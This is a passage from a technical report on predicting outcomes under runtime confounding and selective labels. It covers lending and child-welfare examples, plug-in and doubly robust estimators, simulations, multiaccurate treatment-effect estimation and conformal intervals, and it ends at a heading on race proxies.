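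In lending, let a be the decision to grant the loan, so that Y^a is 1 if the applicant would default on it. The lender never learns Y^a for a refused applicant, who has no loan to default on. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this situation in their 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. They use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a system on data collected under the decision-making it is supposed to improve.

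Selective labels bias a model only when loan officers choose borrowers based on something that is related to default and missing from the model.

### The four conditions

Let A be the decision a person actually received, and let the propensity π(v, z) be the probability that someone with features v in group z received decision a. (This differs from the earlier π(v), the probability of belonging to group Z = 1.) In the worked example, suppose past officers approved 80% of applicants from group Z = 0 and 40% of those from group Z = 1, whatever their credit history. Then π(v, 0) = 0.8 and π(v, 1) = 0.4.

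Coston and colleagues define the problem by four conditions, in which ⊥ means "is independent of":

- Training ignorability: Y^a ⊥ A given V and Z. Among people with the same features and the same group, those who received decision a would fare no differently under it than those who didn't.
- Runtime confounding: Y^a is not independent of A given V alone. Among people with the same features but possibly different groups, the ones who received decision a do differ from the rest.
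- Consistency: Y = Y^a for everyone who received decision a. Coston adds, in the plain-language account, that the decision about one person must not affect another person's outcome.
- Positivity: π(V, Z) is at least some ε greater than zero, so every type of person had a real chance of receiving decision a.

Training ignorability is the most demanding of these, and nobody can test it from the data. Suppose that among applicants in group Z = 1 with short credit histories, whose risk is 0.40, half have steady jobs and a risk of 0.30, while the rest have a risk of 0.50. Officers asked about jobs but didn't record the answers, and approved 60% of those with steady jobs and 20% of the others. The approval rate for these applicants is still 40%, but the approved loans default at a rate of 0.35 rather than 0.40. Knowing Z doesn't help with this error, and neither of the methods below can remove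 it.

Comparing loan officers may help. If some are stricter than others, an applicant whom one officer refused might have received a loan from another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to learn about people whose outcomes are missing. Coston and colleagues instead assume that the records contain everything relevant that officers used.

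Positivity fails if officers never lent to some type of applicant. A lender could still extrapolate an estimate for that type from other applicants, but it could not check that estimate against its data.

Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues point out a further assumption that the 2020 paper leaves implicit (*Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, 2026). Among people with the same features, the potential outcomes must have the same distribution in deployment as in the training data. In the worked example, three quarters of applicants with short histories belong to group Z = 1, so their average risk is 0.375. If the lender used its model in a city where the share was one half, these applicants' average risk would be 0.35, and the model would overstate it.

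### The target and how to find it

The prediction target is

ν(v) = E[Y^a | V = v],

the average outcome among people with features v if all of them received decision a. This is the best blind prediction from earlier in the report, with the outcome now tied to a particular decision. It concerns one decision, not the difference between two. A lender doesn't need to know how much an applicant's risk would change under different loan terms, as Coston and colleagues note, only whether the risk is low enough under terms it can offer.

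The target involves outcomes that nobody saw, but the conditions make it possible to calculate it from those that somebody did:

ν(v) = E[ E[Y^a | V, Z] | V = v ]

= E[ E[Y^a | V, Z, A = a] | V = v ]

= E[ E[Y | V, Z, A = a] | V = v ].

The first line is the law of total expectation. The second uses training ignorability, which lets the analyst look only at people who received decision a, since they are like everyone else in their group. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. Positivity ensures that there are people to average over.

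The inner average is the outcome model, μ(v, z), estimated from granted loans only. The outer average runs over all applicants, including those the lender refused. Refused applicants have no repayment record, but the lender knows their features and group, which is enough to weight each group correctly.

In the example, this gives the best blind predictions calculated earlier, 0.133 for a long history and 0.375 for a short one.

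These predictions still include the proxy effect. To remove it with Pope and Sydnor's averaging formula, a lender has to weight the groups by their shares of applicants, not borrowers. Group Z = 0 makes up half of the applicants but two thirds of the borrowers, so using the borrowers' shares would give 0.133 and 0.333 instead of 0.15 and 0.35.

### What standard practice gets wrong

The usual procedure is to take the cases that received decision a and fit a model to V. Coston and colleagues call this treatment-conditional regression. It estimates

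ω(v) = E[Y | V = v, A = a].

In the example, 100 applicants lead to 60 loans. Of the 40 borrowers with long histories, 32 are from group Z = 0 and 8 from group Z = 1. Of the 20 with short histories, 8 are from group Z = 0 and 12 from group Z = 1. The model therefore predicts

ω(1) = (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.12,

ω(0) = (0.4 × 0.30) + (0.6 × 0.40) = 0.36.

The correct values are 0.133 and 0.375. A lender that approved all 100 applicants would expect 21.6 defaults and get 23.

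The general formula for the error follows from writing both quantities as averages of μ(v, z). Standard practice weights the groups by their shares among people who received decision a, while the target weights them by their shares among everyone with features v. Subtracting one from the other gives the confounding bias:

b(v) = ω(v) − ν(v) = Σ_z μ(v, z) × [P(Z = z | V = v, A = a) − P(Z = z | V = v)].

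With two groups, this equals the difference between their risks times the change in the share of group Z = 1. For long histories it is 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.333) = −0.013, and for short ones it is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.015.

Bayes' rule turns the formula into another useful form. A group's share among people who received decision a is its share among everyone with features v, multiplied by π(v, z) / P(A = a | V = v). Substituting this gives

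b(v) = Cov(μ(V, Z), π(V, Z) | V = v) / P(A = a | V = v).

The bias is negative if officers favoured the lower-risk group and positive if they favoured the higher-risk one. It disappears if, among people with the same features, the groups have equal risk or officers treated them alike. Coston and colleagues describe runtime confounding as equivalent to risk and officers' decisions both depending on Z, but with three or more groups the effects of these dependences can cancel out. If three equally large groups have risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and officers approved 50%, 80% and 50% of them, standard practice correctly predicts 0.20.

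The formula also implies that, with two groups, the bias can't exceed the difference between their risks. Even if officers had turned away almost everyone in group Z = 1, the prediction for short histories in the example would fall no lower than 0.30, the risk in group Z = 0. This error is therefore small for a lender whose available features already explain most of the difference in risk between the groups.

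For yes-or-no outcomes, Coston and colleagues prove that standard practice understates risk in settings like child welfare, where officials intervene in the cases they consider most dangerous. Let A = 0 mean no investigation and Y^0 = 1 mean harm without one. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y^0 = 1 | V, A = 0) = P(Y^0 = 1 | V) × P(A = 0 | V, Y^0 = 1) / P(A = 0 | V).

If call workers are less likely to leave a case uninvestigated when the child would come to harm, the last fraction is below 1. A model trained on the uninvestigated cases will then underestimate the danger of not investigating.

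Testing the model on other past loans won't reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that such a test measures error only among people who received a loan. In the example, another sample of past loans would default at rates of 0.12 and 0.36, so the biased model would appear perfectly accurate and the correct one would appear to overestimate defaults. Coston and colleagues offer an evaluation procedure that corrects for the missing outcomes.

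### Why a guess or a parity constraint doesn't help

A lender might try to restore the missing attribute by guessing it from the available features. Coston and colleagues dismiss this in a footnote, because a guess f(V) adds nothing to V:

E[Y | V = v, f(v), A = a] = ω(v).

If the lender guesses that everyone with a short credit history belongs to group Z = 1, the guess adds no information beyond credit history. A model trained on granted loans that uses both credit history and the guess still predicts 0.12 and 0.36.

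The lender could instead train the model on the real attribute and enter the guess only at decision time. The model would then predict 0.10 for long histories and 0.40 for short ones, which is also wrong. Using the probability that an applicant belongs to each group works better than a single guess, provided that the probabilities are estimated from all applicants. For short histories, weighting the two groups' risks by one quarter and three quarters gives exactly 0.375. This weighted average is the formula for ν(v), so it is no longer a workaround. If the lender estimated the probabilities from its borrowers, they would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the prediction would be 0.36 again.

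The blind classifiers trained for parity have the same bias, because they estimate risk from the recorded outcomes without adjusting for Z's effect on which outcomes the lender recorded. Coston and colleagues make the same criticism of learning using privileged information, a technique that trains a model with extra variables it won't have when it makes predictions.

Parity among past borrowers may also not carry over to applicants. Suppose officers lent to members of group Z = 1 almost only when they had long histories, but ignored history in group Z = 0. A rule that approves everyone with a long history would then select nearly all past borrowers from group Z = 1 and 80% of those from group Z = 0, so it would seem to favour group Z = 1. Among applicants, it would select 40% of group Z = 1 and 80% of group Z = 0.

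### The plug-in method

The formula for ν(v) contains one average inside another, and the simpler of the two methods estimates them in that order. Coston and colleagues call it the plug-in approach:

1. Using only cases that received decision a, fit a model of the outcome Y on V and Z. This is the estimated outcome model, μ̂.
2. Use μ̂ to calculate a predicted outcome for every case in the training data, including those that did not receive decision a.
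3. Fit a model of these predicted outcomes on V alone.

The lender deploys only the model from step 3, which doesn't need Z. Of the 40 applicants with short histories in the example, 10 get a predicted outcome of 0.30 and 30 get 0.40. The final model uses only the length of the history, so it predicts the average, 0.375, for all 40.

A flexible enough outcome model will partly memorise the noise in the loans it trained on. If the lender used the same loans in step 3, the final model could fit that noise as if it were a real pattern. Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst splits the data into two random halves, fits μ̂ on one half and the final model on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two final models.

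The weakness of the plug-in method is that it relies on the outcome model μ̂. If μ̂ puts the risk of group Z = 1 with short histories at 0.30 instead of 0.40, all 40 applicants get 0.30, and the error carries into the final prediction. The method does not use the actual defaults of borrowers in that group to correct the estimate, though they would show that it is too low.

### The doubly robust method

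The doubly robust method adds that check. It also fits a model of past decisions, π̂, which estimates how likely each person was to receive decision a. An estimator is doubly robust if it stays correct when either the outcome model or the decision model is correct, so the analyst has two chances to get it right. The procedure is:

1. Using only cases that received decision a, fit the outcome model μ̂ on V and Z.
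2. Using all cases, fit the decision model π̂ on V and Z.
3. Calculate a corrected outcome for every case, which statisticians call a pseudo-outcome:

   φ = μ̂(V, Z) + (1{A = a} / π̂(V, Z)) × (Y − μ̂(V, Z)).

4. Fit a model of φ on V alone, and deploy that.

The term 1{A = a} equals 1 for people who received decision a and 0 for everyone else. A refused applicant's pseudo-outcome is therefore the prediction μ̂. For a borrower, the method adds the observed outcome minus μ̂, multiplied by 1/π̂ so that the borrower also represents similar applicants who were refused. If officers approved 40% of a group, each borrower in it represents 2.5 applicants.

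Take 100 applicants from group Z = 1 with short histories. Officers granted 40 loans, of which 16 ended in default and 24 were repaid, and refused the other 60 applicants. With both models correct (μ̂ = 0.40 and π̂ = 0.4), a borrower who defaulted gets a pseudo-outcome of

0.40 + (1 − 0.40)/0.4 = 1.9.

One who repaid gets 0.40 + (0 − 0.40)/0.4 = −0.6, and a refused applicant gets 0.40. The average is

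(16 × 1.9 + 24 × (−0.6) + 60 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.40.

The table repeats the calculation with errors in one or both models.

| Outcome model (true risk 0.40) | Decision model (true rate 0.4) | Defaulted (16) | Repaid (24) | Refused (60) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 2.05 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
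| 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The average stays at 0.40 if only one model is wrong. When both are wrong, it is off by 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the plug-in method.

For cross-fitting, Coston and colleagues divide the data into three parts. They fit the outcome model on the first, the decision model on the second and the final model on the third. They then rotate the parts so that each is used once to fit each model, and average the three final models.

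The idea of regressing a corrected outcome on a few chosen variables already existed. Kennedy (2023), in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, credits Mark van der Laan with proposing it for treatment effects, which are differences between two potential outcomes. Coston and colleagues, including Kennedy, applied it to predicting the outcome under a single decision when some of the confounders cannot be used in the prediction.

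### Why the errors multiply

The last row of the table follows a simple rule. Averaging φ over the people with features v and subtracting the target leaves

E[φ | V = v] − ν(v) = E[ (π/π̂ − 1) × (μ − μ̂) | V = v ],

where π, π̂, μ and μ̂ all depend on V and Z. To see this, note that a share π of each group received decision a, and their outcomes average μ. The correction therefore adds (π/π̂)(μ − μ̂) on average to a prediction that was off by μ̂ − μ. In the last row of the table, this is (0.4/0.5 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.30) = −0.02. If either bracket is zero, so is the bias.

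Coston and colleagues turn this into bounds on the mean squared error at each v. They compare each two-stage method with an "oracle", the final model an analyst could fit if they knew Y^a for every person in the data. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

- Standard practice: (error in estimating ω) + b(v)².
- Plug-in: (oracle's error) + E[(μ̂ − μ)² | V = v].
- Doubly robust: (oracle's error) + E[(π̂ − π)² | V = v] × E[(μ̂ − μ)² | V = v].

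More data shrinks every term except b(v)², so the bias of standard practice remains however large the sample. The plug-in method's error includes the outcome model's full error. The doubly robust method instead multiplies that error by the decision model's error, which gives a much smaller term when both errors are small. If both models are typically off by 0.1, the extra term is 0.01 for the plug-in method and 0.0001 for the doubly robust one.

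Constant factors can cancel this advantage. The doubly robust bound comes from the formula above, which divides by π̂, so its constant includes 1/ε², where ε is the smallest value π̂ takes. If some applicants had only a 10% chance of approval, that factor is 100, which raises 0.0001 back to 0.01.

The correction can increase the error if the propensity is badly underestimated. Suppose the decision model estimates the approval rate at 0.1 when it is really 0.4, and the outcome model's estimate is again 0.30. The bias is then (4 − 1) × 0.10 = 0.30, so the pseudo-outcomes average 0.70. The plug-in method's 0.30 would have been more accurate. In general, the correction increases the error for a group whenever π̂ is less than half of π. *CATE meets ML* (2021) likewise warns that extreme propensity estimates can produce very large pseudo-outcomes.

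The proofs for the two-stage methods also require separate data for each stage and a final model that is "stable". Coston and colleagues relied on an earlier version of the theory, from Kennedy (2020). *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* defines stability with two requirements. Adding a constant to every outcome must raise every prediction by the same constant, and two outcomes with the same average at each v must be about equally easy to predict. Coston and colleagues concede that linear regression may not meet the second requirement, though a weaker condition still gives a bound on the error averaged over everyone. Kennedy's 2023 paper replaces both requirements with a single one and proves that it holds for a large class of methods, including linear regression and some random forests.

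### Predictions outside the possible range

Although default is coded as 0 or 1, the pseudo-outcomes in the example range from −0.6 to 1.9. Their averages over many people are correct, but where data are sparse, a flexible final model may fit them so closely that it predicts a risk below 0 or above 1. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek (2023), in *Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes*, identify this as a general weakness of methods that regress transformed outcomes.

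Their alternative keeps the recorded outcome of everyone who received decision a and fills in the others with predictions. If the outcome model predicts 0.40, the group of 100 applicants has 16 ones, 24 zeros and 60 values of 0.40, which again average 0.40. If it predicts 0.30, the average is only 0.34. They therefore first use the propensities to adjust the outcome model until the correction that the doubly robust method would have made is close to zero. In this group, the adjustment moves the prediction from 0.30 towards the 0.40 seen among borrowers. Every value stays between 0 and 1, and the method still protects against small errors in either model.

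### When each method should do best

The one advantage of standard practice is that it fits one model instead of two or three. If the confounding is slight and the lender has little data, the extra estimation may add more error than it removes by reducing bias. In the worked example, the squared bias of standard practice for applicants with short histories is 0.015², or about 0.0002. Splitting the loans by group and reweighting them makes the plug-in estimate slightly noisier. If the lender knows the mix of groups among its applicants, the plug-in method needs only a little over 120 or so loans to people with short histories to have a lower expected error than standard practice. With dozens of features instead of one, it would need many more.

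The choice between the plug-in and doubly robust methods depends mostly on how many features the lender withholds. Under standard assumptions, the squared error in estimating a function of p variables from n cases shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β + p)), where β measures how smooth the function is. Suppose β is 2 for every function and the lender has 10,000 cases, with 4 available features and 8 withheld ones. Ignoring constants, the oracle's error is 0.01, because it estimates a function of only 4 variables. The outcome and decision models each use all 12 features, so each has an error of 0.1. The error bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 for the plug-in method and 0.01 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.02 for the doubly robust one.

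Withholding a single protected attribute such as sex is a much milder case. The analyst can fit a separate outcome model for each sex using the same 4 features, so the outcome model's error is also around 0.01. The plug-in bound falls to about 0.02 and the doubly robust bound to about 0.01. Similarly, for models in which only a few of many variables matter, Coston and colleagues expect the two methods to perform alike when most variables are available at decision time, and the doubly robust method to do better when most are not.

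In the worked example, the two methods can give identical results. If the lender estimates μ̂ as the default rate among borrowers in each of the table's four cells, and doesn't split its data, the borrowers' errors in each cell add up to zero, so the correction is zero. The correction matters only if the outcome model makes a simplifying assumption, such as that each feature has the same effect in both groups.

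For a lender that withholds only race or sex, the stronger reason to use the doubly robust method is that the lender may be able to model its past decisions more accurately than default. Its officers may have followed written rules that a model can reproduce closely, while default depends on job losses and illnesses that the lender cannot predict from an application form. The reverse holds if officers relied heavily on personal judgment, or if some groups had very low approval rates.

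These comparisons rest on upper bounds, which can't show that a method does badly. Coston and colleagues stated in the conference version that the plug-in method could not match the oracle's rate of error, but in their April 2021 revision they say only that the bound doesn't prove it can. A lender also won't know how strong the confounding is, so they recommend building all three models and choosing the one with the lowest estimated error.

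## 2020 to 2026: tests and extensions of prediction under runtime confounding

Coston and colleagues compared standard practice, the plug-in method and the doubly robust method on simulated data and on child-welfare records. The right answers were known only for the simulated data. Later researchers extended the problem to models applied to a new population and to predictions given as a range.

### Simulations

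Each simulated case had 500 variables, most of them irrelevant. In the main setup, the final model could use 400 of them, and the other 100 were available only during training. The outcome was the sum of 25 available variables, up to 45 withheld ones and random noise. Higher-risk cases were less likely to receive the decision being studied, much as call workers are less likely to leave a dangerous case uninvestigated. The researchers ran each simulation 300 times, training the models on 1,000 cases each time.

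They first fitted every model with the lasso, a form of linear regression that gives many variables a weight of zero. Standard practice did well when few of the withheld variables mattered, but its error grew as more of them mattered. The doubly robust method was the most accurate whenever there was any confounding. All three methods did better when withheld variables were positively correlated with available ones, because the available ones then contained some of the missing information.

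The next experiment tested final models that are too simple to capture the true pattern. An agency may insist on such a model so that its staff can follow the formula. In this experiment, the outcome also depended on the squares of some available variables, which the final model couldn't use. The models from the earlier stages could use them, because the agency would discard those models after training. The table gives the mean squared errors with 20 relevant withheld variables.

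| Method | Final model can fit the true pattern | Final model is too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 16.64 | 35.52 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 |

With a suitable final model, the doubly robust method's error is a third lower than that of standard practice and 10% lower than that of the plug-in method. When the final model is too simple, the choice of method matters much less. By the simulation's formulas, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 36, and no linear model without the squared terms could get below 24. Standard practice was therefore hardly better than predicting the average. Most of the doubly robust method's error of 31.33 comes from omitting the squared terms, and correcting for confounding can't reduce that part.

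When the researchers replaced the lasso with random forests, which average many decision trees, every method's error was much higher and the ranking changed. Standard practice was the most accurate when there was little confounding, and it matched the doubly robust method when there was more. It clearly beat both alternatives when the final model had few variables. A thousand cases are few for a random forest with 500 variables, so estimation error was probably much larger than the bias.

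One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, noted that more data should reduce the estimation error but not the bias of standard practice. The reviewer regretted that no experiment confirmed this. The published simulations don't vary the sample size systematically either.

The same reviewer called standard practice a straw man and had never heard of analysts dropping known confounders because they would be missing later. The reviewer expected analysts to fill in the missing values at decision time instead. This criticism is weaker for race, which the commonly used court risk scores leave out, but the published experiments lack a comparison with filling in the values, which would have been useful. In the worked example, a lender that trains with Z and then assumes that everyone with a short credit history belongs to group Z = 1 has a mean squared error of 0.1640,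 compared with 0.1633 for standard practice and 0.1631 for the correct blind prediction. Guessing the attribute can therefore be less accurate than ignoring it.

Two features of the simulations limit what a lender can conclude from them. The researchers trained every stage on the same data because practitioners may be reluctant to split their data, but the proofs require splitting. The researchers also withheld dozens of relevant variables, so a lender that withholds only race should expect smaller differences between the methods.

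All three methods made their largest errors on the highest-risk cases. Standard practice understated risk at every level of predicted risk, and the two corrected methods still understated it at the high end. Coston and colleagues do not identify the reason. The lasso may be part of it, because it shrinks weights towards zero and so pulls predictions towards the average.

### Measuring error when outcomes are missing

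A lender can't choose between the three models by testing them on past loans. In the worked example, standard practice has a mean squared error of 0.147 on past loans but 0.163 over all applicants. Coston and colleagues estimate the error over everyone by treating each squared error as an outcome and applying the doubly robust correction to it.

Let ν̂ be the finished model. Using test cases that received decision a, the analyst fits a model η̂ that predicts the squared error from V and Z. The analyst also fits a model π̂ of past decisions. The estimated error is the average, over all test cases, of

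η̂(V, Z) + (1{A = a} / π̂(V, Z)) × ((Y − ν̂(V))² − η̂(V, Z)).

As in the prediction method, each borrower also represents similar applicants whom officers refused. The analyst fits η̂ and π̂ on one half of the test data, applies the formula to the other half, then swaps the halves. The result comes with a confidence interval.

To check the procedure, the researchers trained the three models once and measured their true errors on 10,000 simulated cases. The errors were 77.53 for standard practice, 74.12 for the plug-in method and 72.68 for the doubly robust one. About 57.5 of each error comes from noise and withheld variables that no blind model could predict in this simulation. The researchers then applied the procedure to 100 test sets of 2,000 cases each. It correctly ranked the doubly robust model first in 81% of them, but ranked the plug-in model first in 14% and standard practice first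 in 5%. This is a good result, given that the errors of the two best models differ by only 2%.

The procedure assumes, like the methods it evaluates, that the records contain all the relevant information officials used. If loan officers acted on information they didn't write down, a model and the test of it can be wrong for the same reason.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The real data came from more than 30,000 calls, concerning over 70,000 children, to the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Coston and colleagues predicted whether the agency would offer services to a family if it investigated the call. The available features came from county records, such as the family's history with child welfare, the courts and mental health services. The final models could not use race or the allegations made in the call.

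The researchers trained the models on about 27,000 children and tested them on 50,000, keeping siblings in the same set. They used random forests for the early stages and the lasso for the final models. By their own evaluation procedure, the mean squared error was 0.290 for standard practice, 0.249 for the plug-in method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one.

Both corrections reduced the error by about 14%, far more than chance would explain, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error. The standard-practice model was trained only on calls that a worker had found worrying enough to investigate, so it presumably overestimated the need for services in the other calls. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the workers' screening decisions, using race and the allegations as inputs. Its error in predicting the actual outcome was even higher, at 0.321.

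Coston and colleagues suggest that the corrected models could help workers identify children at risk better than standard practice does. That may be true, but the errors are high in absolute terms. When a yes-or-no outcome is coded as 1 or 0, a model that predicts 0.5 for every family has a mean squared error of 0.25. The corrected models barely improve on that, and standard practice is worse. The corrected models might still rank families usefully, but mean squared error doesn't capture ranking well, and the study reports no ranking results.

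The study also can't show how much of the gain came from race, because the researchers withheld race and the allegations together and did not test withholding race alone. A caller's allegations seem likely to affect both the decision to investigate and the family's need for services, so they may well account for most of the gain.

Finally, the comparison assumes that race, the allegations and the county records capture everything relevant that the workers considered. But a call worker also hears the caller's tone and details that don't fit the categories on a form. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted the assumption for parole, the main example in an earlier draft, because officers may only warn some groups for small infractions but bring others in. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer thought the child-welfare data probably had the same problem.

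### An ethical objection

NeurIPS also asked an ethics expert to read the paper by Coston and colleagues, and the expert was not comfortable with accepting it. The draft had suggested that parole boards might have relied on race. The expert wrote that if that was unfair, a model that uses race only in training would meet the legal requirements but not resolve the ethical problem, while some existing fairness methods could do both. The area chair accepted the paper, reasoning that runtime confounding arises in many settings besides fairness and that the authors could add a discussion of the fairness research.

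The worked example supports the expert's main point. The predictions for long and short credit histories differ by 0.240 under standard practice and by 0.242 after the correction, so the proxy effect remains. A lender that accepts risks of up to one in three approves the same people either way.

Correcting the predictions can create a disparity. Under standard practice, the predicted risk for a short history is 0.36, so a lender that accepts risks of up to 0.37 would approve everyone. With the correct prediction of 0.375, the lender would refuse everyone with a short history, which is 20% of group Z = 0 and 60% of group Z = 1. These refusals violate parity even though they follow from the lender's own limit and accurate estimates of risk.

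The method corrects for officials' unequal treatment of groups in past decisions, but not for bias in the outcomes themselves. In Allegheny County, the outcome was whether the agency offered services, which officials also decided. If race influenced those offers, an accurate model would reproduce that influence in its predictions.

The expert's alternative, training for parity, doesn't correct for runtime confounding. The area chair thought researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, since the 2020 method is only a series of regressions, but that doing so would take real work. The Allegheny study reports no error rates or selection rates by race, so we can't tell from it whether the corrected models would have treated Black families better or worse.

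### Treatment effects in an unknown population

The 2020 methods assume that people in deployment resemble those in the training data, but organisations often use a model in places other than where it was built. Hundreds of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants. The Framingham score for heart disease overestimates risk in Asian populations. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) addresses such changes for estimates of the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among people with the same features. It uses multiaccuracy to protect these estimates without knowing the new population in advance.

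Their basic method fits one outcome model to people who received a treatment and another to people who didn't. It corrects each model on a separate auditing sample, using a boosting algorithm similar to Multiaccuracy Boost, then subtracts one model's prediction from the other's.

This helps because a model's average error in a new population equals a weighted average of its errors in the old one. In the worked example, 60% of applicants have long credit histories. Suppose only 30% do in a second city. Weighting each current applicant with a long history by 0.5 and each one with a short history by 1.75 reproduces the second city's mix. A model that predicts 0.23 for everyone is right on average among the current applicants but about 0.07 too low in the second city. An auditor that tried those weights on the current applicants would find the same error without any data from the second city.

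A multiaccurate model passes this test for every set of weights in the auditor's collection. If the collection includes the weights that describe the new population, each outcome model's average error in that population is at most α, and the error in the average treatment effect is at most 2α. A lender needs only the outcome model for granted loans.

The guarantee requires that the features explain who received the treatment, that everyone had a real chance of either decision, and that people with the same features have the same average outcomes in both populations. A blind lender may not meet the last condition, because the mix of groups among people with the same credit history can differ between cities, and weights based on credit history can't correct for that.

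Kern and colleagues argue that the method can also handle an unrecorded confounder if the collection contains suitable weights, although nobody can check from the data whether it does. The worked example shows that the method fails for a blind lender auditing its own past loans. The biased predictions of standard practice are correct on average among past borrowers at each length of credit history, so they pass every audit whose weights depend only on credit history.

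The researchers' other proposal, which is more promising here, is to fit the models to a large set of ordinary records and audit them on a small randomised trial. A lender could run such a trial by approving a random sample of applicants. Of those with short histories, 37.5% would default, showing that the biased prediction of 36% was too low. But the lender would need about 4,000 loans to this group before the difference reached two standard errors, and it would have to lend to many people it would normally refuse.

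In the simulations, cases had 10 features, and the auditing sample contained 500 cases from the original population. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effects in one simulation, averaged over 25 runs. A causal forest is a random forest designed to estimate treatment effects.

| Training cases | Change in population | Two outcome models | After multiaccurate correction | Causal forest |
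|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 14.99 | 23.65 | 12.52 |
| 500 | Strongest | 40.18 | 22.70 | 54.01 |
| 5,000 | None | 6.97 | 6.14 | 2.62 |
| 5,000 | Strongest | 18.62 | 14.42 | 10.36 |

With little training data and a large change in population, the correction nearly halved the error. The resulting error was slightly lower than the 24.46 from two outcome models reweighted to match the new population. With 5,000 cases, the causal forest was more accurate in both situations.

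Part of the gain with 500 cases may come from more data, because the corrected models had the auditing sample and the causal forest didn't. The correction was also sometimes unstable. With 2,000 training cases and a moderate change, the average error was 541.18 with correction and 19.44 without it, presumably because of one or two very bad runs.

In a simulation with an unrecorded confounder, auditing on a trial of 500 people reduced the error from 86.40 to 30.54. A causal forest trained on the trial alone had an error of only 7.71 when the trial's participants resembled the target population. When the participants differed most from that population, the forest's error rose to 117.40, while the corrected models' error was 35.91. A randomised trial is therefore best used on its own if its participants are representative, and as a check on larger records if they aren't.

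Kern and colleagues also used data from the Women's Health Initiative to estimate hormone therapy's effect on blood pressure. The initiative studied the therapy in about 52,000 women in an observational study and 14,500 in a trial. Auditing on the trial improved the two-model estimates when the models used only age and ethnicity, but not when they also used features such as smoking, weight and earlier blood pressure.

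### Prediction intervals

The methods described so far predict an average outcome, but individual outcomes may fall far from it. Barnatchez and colleagues instead produce an interval that should contain the outcome for a chosen share of people, such as 90%. In their example, one hospital has detailed records on stroke patients, including blood flow in the brain, which influences treatment. Another hospital wants to predict how long its patients would stay under a given treatment, but it records only simpler measures such as age and blood pressure.

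They start from conformal prediction, a general technique for building such intervals. The analyst sets some cases aside, measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual outcomes, and finds the distance that 90% of the errors fall within. If 90% of predicted hospital stays are within three days of the actual ones, the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus three days.

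Under runtime confounding, the analyst sees misses only for patients who received the treatment at the first hospital, and these may not represent patients at the second. Each miss therefore gets a weight of

(1 / g) × (1 − κ) / κ,

where g is the probability of receiving the treatment given all the recorded features, and κ is the probability that a patient with the available features comes from the first hospital. A patient who had a 40% chance of treatment counts 2.5 times. If patients with the same available features are twice as common at the second hospital, relative to its size, the weight doubles again.

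The main method adds two models that predict how likely a miss is to fall within a given distance, one using all the features and the other using only the available ones. Errors multiply, as in doubly robust prediction, so the gap between actual and intended coverage depends on the error in g times the error in the full-feature model, plus the error in κ times the error in the available-feature model. If all four errors were 0.1, these terms would add up to 0.02, ignoring constants. The gap also depends on sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

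Barnatchez and colleagues rely on the same assumptions as the 2020 methods, including that patients with the same available features would have similar outcomes at both hospitals. This assumption holds if the hospitals get similar results for fully comparable patients and if, among patients with the same available features, the withheld features are similarly distributed at both hospitals. It could fail if one hospital has more staff and sends patients home sooner.

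The method was tested on simulated data with 5, 10 or 15 withheld confounders and a target of 90% coverage. A similar method that ignored runtime confounding missed the target at every sample size, and by more as the number of confounders grew. The direction of the error depended on how the analyst measured the misses, so a user couldn't simply widen the intervals to be safe. The weighted intervals and the main method both came close to 90% coverage, and the main method's intervals were usually at least as narrow.

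The researchers also generated 1,000 datasets based on a national study of American students. Ignoring runtime confounding again gave the wrong coverage and produced the widest intervals. Simple weighting did well at every sample size, while the main method was slightly off target, probably because its two extra models were hard to fit. An analyst may therefore prefer simple weighting when the relationships those models estimate are complicated.

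For a protected attribute, the main weakness of these intervals is that the 90% coverage rate applies to the whole population, not to each group. If one group makes up 80% of people and its intervals contain the true outcome 95% of the time, the other group's intervals could contain it only 70% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. Intervals are more useful for hospital stays or financial losses than for loan default, which has only two possible outcomes, so an interval can only contain one or both.

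Nobody can verify the assumptions from the data alone. Barnatchez and colleagues propose measuring how far coverage would fall if the assumptions failed. They suggest building on a 2025 paper by Zhenghao Zeng and colleagues that does a similar analysis for average treatment effects under runtime confounding.

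## From 2021: multiaccurate proxies for the attribute

Most of the methods so far require model builders to see Z during training, which many can't do. A lender's compliance department may hold applicants' race but keep it from the teams that write credit models, and a car lender usually has no record of race. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022, first released in 2021) proposes that a team with access to Z train an attribute proxy, an estimate of Z calculated from V. Other teams, which never see Z, then use the proxy in its place to train models that meet a fairness standard.

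Regulators and companies had been estimating race for years before 2021, mainly to check decisions for discrimination. Their experience shows what can go wrong when an estimate replaces the real attribute.

### Race from surname and address

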